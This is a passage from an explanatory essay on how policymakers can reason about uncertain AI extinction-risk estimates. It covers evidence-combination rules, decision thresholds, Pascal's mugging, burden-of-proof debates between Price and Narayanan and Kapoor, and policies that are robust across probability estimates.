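| What the experts' triplets assume | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
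| The rest is certainty of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

In all five rows the experts state "15%" and "20%", but the combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, mostly because of their unstated views about the remainder. This supports Lohn's case for asking about those views. If the experts have read the same articles, neither rule is suitable, because both would count the articles twice. For that case Lohn recommends a version of geometric pooling, which gives the two 30%-reliable experts a Belief of 5.2%.

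Dempster's rule can also give bizarre results. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so the rule discards the conflict and makes the tumour certain. Defenders can answer that multiplying ordinary probabilities would do the same, and that the doctors' mistake was to rule out each other's main diagnosis completely. Yager's rule avoids the false certainty by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, which gives little guidance on how to treat the patient.

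Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. He also says that experts using his triplets must still quantify something they can't know, and that triplets may be less accurate than probabilities because people have had less practice with them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, warned that Belief and Plausibility are not always the lowest and highest values a probability could have. But he praised them as a language for describing evidence.

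A more practical worry is that Plausibility is high whenever people know little. Lohn says that large Plausibility figures for AI may motivate more aggressive policy. But someone who knows nothing about a danger has the triplet [0, 0, 1], which makes even a far-fetched danger 100% plausible. A legislator who acted on Plausibility alone would have to prepare for every danger that nobody had studied.

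Lohn's triplets describe ignorance but don't include a rule for acting on it, so Elga's problem also arises with the half-seen die. Suppose his two bets are about whether a star will come up. If you treat the 17% and 67% as the ends of a range, a permissive rule allows you to reject both bets and miss out on the sure $5.

Even so, policymakers could use his main recommendation without any of the mathematics. He wants them to ask how probable a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence for it is, and how strong the evidence against it is.

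### When a disagreement affects a decision

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on what to do. Suppose a measure costs C and would remove a share r of the risk of a loss L. If p is the probability of the loss without the measure, someone who weighs losses by their probability should support it when

p × r × L > C, or p > C ÷ (r × L)

The right-hand side is a threshold, so the exact value of p matters only if people's estimates fall on different sides of it. In the table, the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the measure. The two probabilities are the superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

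| Share of the risk removed | Threshold | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | worth it | worth it |
| 10% | 1% | not worth it | worth it |
| 2% | 5% | not worth it | not worth it |

A superforecaster and an AI expert with these estimates could argue for months about which is right, as the tournament's participants did, but the answer would affect the decision only for the measure that removes 10% of the risk. A legislator could save time by estimating the threshold before asking anyone for a p(doom).

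This calculation assumes that people agree about r, but they often don't. A pessimist at 70% may think AI is so hard to control that a licensing law would remove only 1% of the risk, so for her p × r is 0.7%. For a moderate at 3% who thinks the law would halve the risk, it is 1.5%. The moderate therefore has about twice as much reason to support the law, although someone who knew only their probabilities would expect the opposite.

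A measure can also raise the risk. Suppose a restriction has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by 10% and a 20% chance of raising it by 50%, perhaps by moving development to less careful companies. On average it would raise the risk by 2%, so no value of p could justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. The dispute over p(doom) is therefore largely irrelevant to their position, although they need some evidence about r.

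Resilience matters when a person can wait. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 million, so that the threshold is 10%. Priya and Tom are both at 20% and should both buy it if they have to decide today. If they can see the safety tests first, Priya gains nothing by waiting, because she would buy it at 18% or at 22%. Tom would buy it at 50% but not at 5%. His expected cost if he waits is

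2/3 × $5 million + 1/3 × $10 million ≈ $6.7 million

which is $3.3 million less than buying now. He should be willing to pay up to that much for the tests. But he saves this money only if the loss can't happen while he waits and the precaution will still work afterwards. People who want to regulate AI early usually doubt both.

Legislators also need to know what the numbers mean. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Her remark bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. A threshold for action would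 at least show whether 15% was high or low for the decision at hand.

### Vast stakes and Pascal's mugging

The threshold for action falls as the possible loss grows. If AI could kill all eight billion people now alive, a 1% chance of that is 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a government taking such a figure literally would have to spend vastly more on prevention and consider drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They think it would be very unwise to do this because of an estimate with so little basis.

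The threshold falls much further if the loss includes everyone who might live in the future. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but do as much harm as the loss of 8,000 lives. If eight billion lives are at stake, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above one in a million. Counting 10¹⁶ future people as well lowers that threshold to about one in a trillion. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from zero, so the number of lives counted effectively determines the decision.

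Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything you give up in this life. Pascal's mugging, the stranger's threat that Karnofsky used to argue against flat discounts, is a modern version of the wager. Most people think you should refuse to pay the stranger, but philosophers disagree about which step in the reasoning is wrong.

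An old objection to Pascal's wager is that there might equally be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The same objection applies to AI if tiny probabilities count. A restriction on AI has some minute chance of leading to extinction, for instance by delaying a cure for an engineered disease. If stakes of 10¹⁶ lives make a one-in-a-trillion chance of benefit decisive, the same is true of a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm. The size of the stakes therefore can't settle how to act unless someone has reason to think that one of these chances is larger.

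*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) answers the mugging objection by pointing out that most people who worry about AI don't rely on tiny probabilities. Nobody would call a 5% chance of a house fire a mugging, so a listener who thinks researchers are wrong to say 5% or 10% should say so directly. But r can still be tiny. A government might plausibly remove a tenth of the risk, whereas one person's donation might remove a billionth, and then p × r is tiny even for someone who is sure of doom.

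### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor have another objection, which would apply even if someone's probability were correct. They argue that a government must be able to explain its actions to the people it governs, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a law against releasing AI models openly. Most of the burden would fall on companies and researchers who benefit from open models, and the government would have to tell them why. "Experts put the risk at 10%" is not an adequate reason if the experts can't say where the 10% comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies or individuals using such forecasts for their own decisions.

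They infer that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. Price, a philosopher who used to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, puts it on the people who dismiss the danger. He argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people with harmless chest pains as possible heart patients because missing one heart attack is so much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts, by contrast, risk acquitting guilty people because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

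Price criticises a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that *Nature* couldn't possibly have had the expertise to be as sure as that advice required, though he doesn't claim that doomsday is likely. He also cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management said that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

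For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Few people could put the risk of AI catastrophe that low. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2030, one in a million, was ten times too high. The comparison is rather loose, because the aviation figure applies to each flight, whereas AI catastrophe is a single event over an unstated period.

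Much of the disagreement between Price, on one side, and Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other, disappears if one specifies which responses to a risk the low bar applies to. Price wants people to take a risk seriously, which may only mean studying it, and that takes little effort. His principle gives much less support to a very burdensome ban. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with laws that restrict people, and their demand for reasons seems fair for such laws.

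However, a government doesn't always need an agreed probability to give such reasons. If a law is worth its cost at any probability above 0.1%, the government can justify it to a citizen who believes the superforecasters' 0.38% as well as to one who believes the AI experts' 3%. It can't justify the law this way to someone who puts the risk below 0.01%, as LeCun reportedly does. It would have to argue that such a person is wrong, or that they too should allow for being mistaken.

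Doing nothing also needs a justification. People who fear AI have not agreed to let companies build it, and they can reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Price notes that when risk managers can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is itself an option, they always have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state needs stronger reasons to restrict people than to leave them alone. Most liberals would agree, but states do restrict people who endanger others, so the disagreement is still about how great the danger is.

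### Uncertain, therefore safe

Scott Alexander thinks some people argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of this. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that people should go ahead with it. He called extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future" one might imagine.

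Alexander replies with a thought experiment about a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, and nobody would find that reassuring. Killing everyone may be only one of a hundred things the aliens might want, along with studying us, buying uranium or converting us to their religion, but that wouldn't make its probability 1%, because nothing makes the hundred items equally likely. If we treated every item as equally likely, we could lower the probability just by adding far-fetched items to the list.

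He also rejects the idea that a danger has no probability until someone proves it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander's criticism works against anyone who argues from ignorance alone, but Cowen may have a better argument. He says that going ahead with fire was good on the whole, and he warns that destruction is easier to imagine than the ways a society holds together. He may mean that people who accept new technologies without being able to predict the results have usually done well, and that long reflection makes people too pessimistic. This gives a reason for optimism, and critics can test it by asking whether AI resembles those earlier technologies. But it also requires Cowen to know something about the future, so he can't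 defend it by saying that nobody does.

Uncertainty doesn't favour the pessimists either. Arguing that "we have no idea what will happen, therefore we must stop" is the same mistake in the other direction, and a Plausibility close to 100% can make it look rigorous.

### Measures that help whatever the number is

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Requiring AI companies to report serious accidents might be one, since it would also help with fraud, privacy and faulty products. The other benefits of such a policy exceed its cost, so under the formula it is worth adopting at every value of p unless it makes catastrophe more likely.

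A commenter on their essay asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. The table shows why this matters, using made-up figures for three measures on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000. The last three columns show each measure's average gain or loss.

| Measure | Cost | Other benefits | Share of the risk removed | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
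| Accident reporting | 1 | 2 | 1% | +1.04 | +1.3 | +4 |
| Safety research | 1 | 0 | 10% | −0.6 | +2 | +29 |
| A long pause in AI development | 100 | 0 | 50% | −98 | −85 | +50 |

Accident reporting is worthwhile at every probability, but it does little about the catastrophe. A government that adopted only accident reporting would miss a gain of 79 if the right probability were 30%, while one that adopted the pause would lose 98 if it were 0.38%. Safety research comes closest to insuring against a mistake about the probability, since it loses 0.6 if the sceptics are right and gains 29 if the pessimists are. People who can't agree on a probability could sensibly fund both the reporting and the research, and argue only about the pause.

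Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond more quickly to new evidence. A law could name in advance the test results that would trigger a pause. Such a law would cost far less than 100 while the results were good, and citizens could see the reason for a pause before it began. The law's value depends on whether dangerous systems would fail the tests while there was still time to act.
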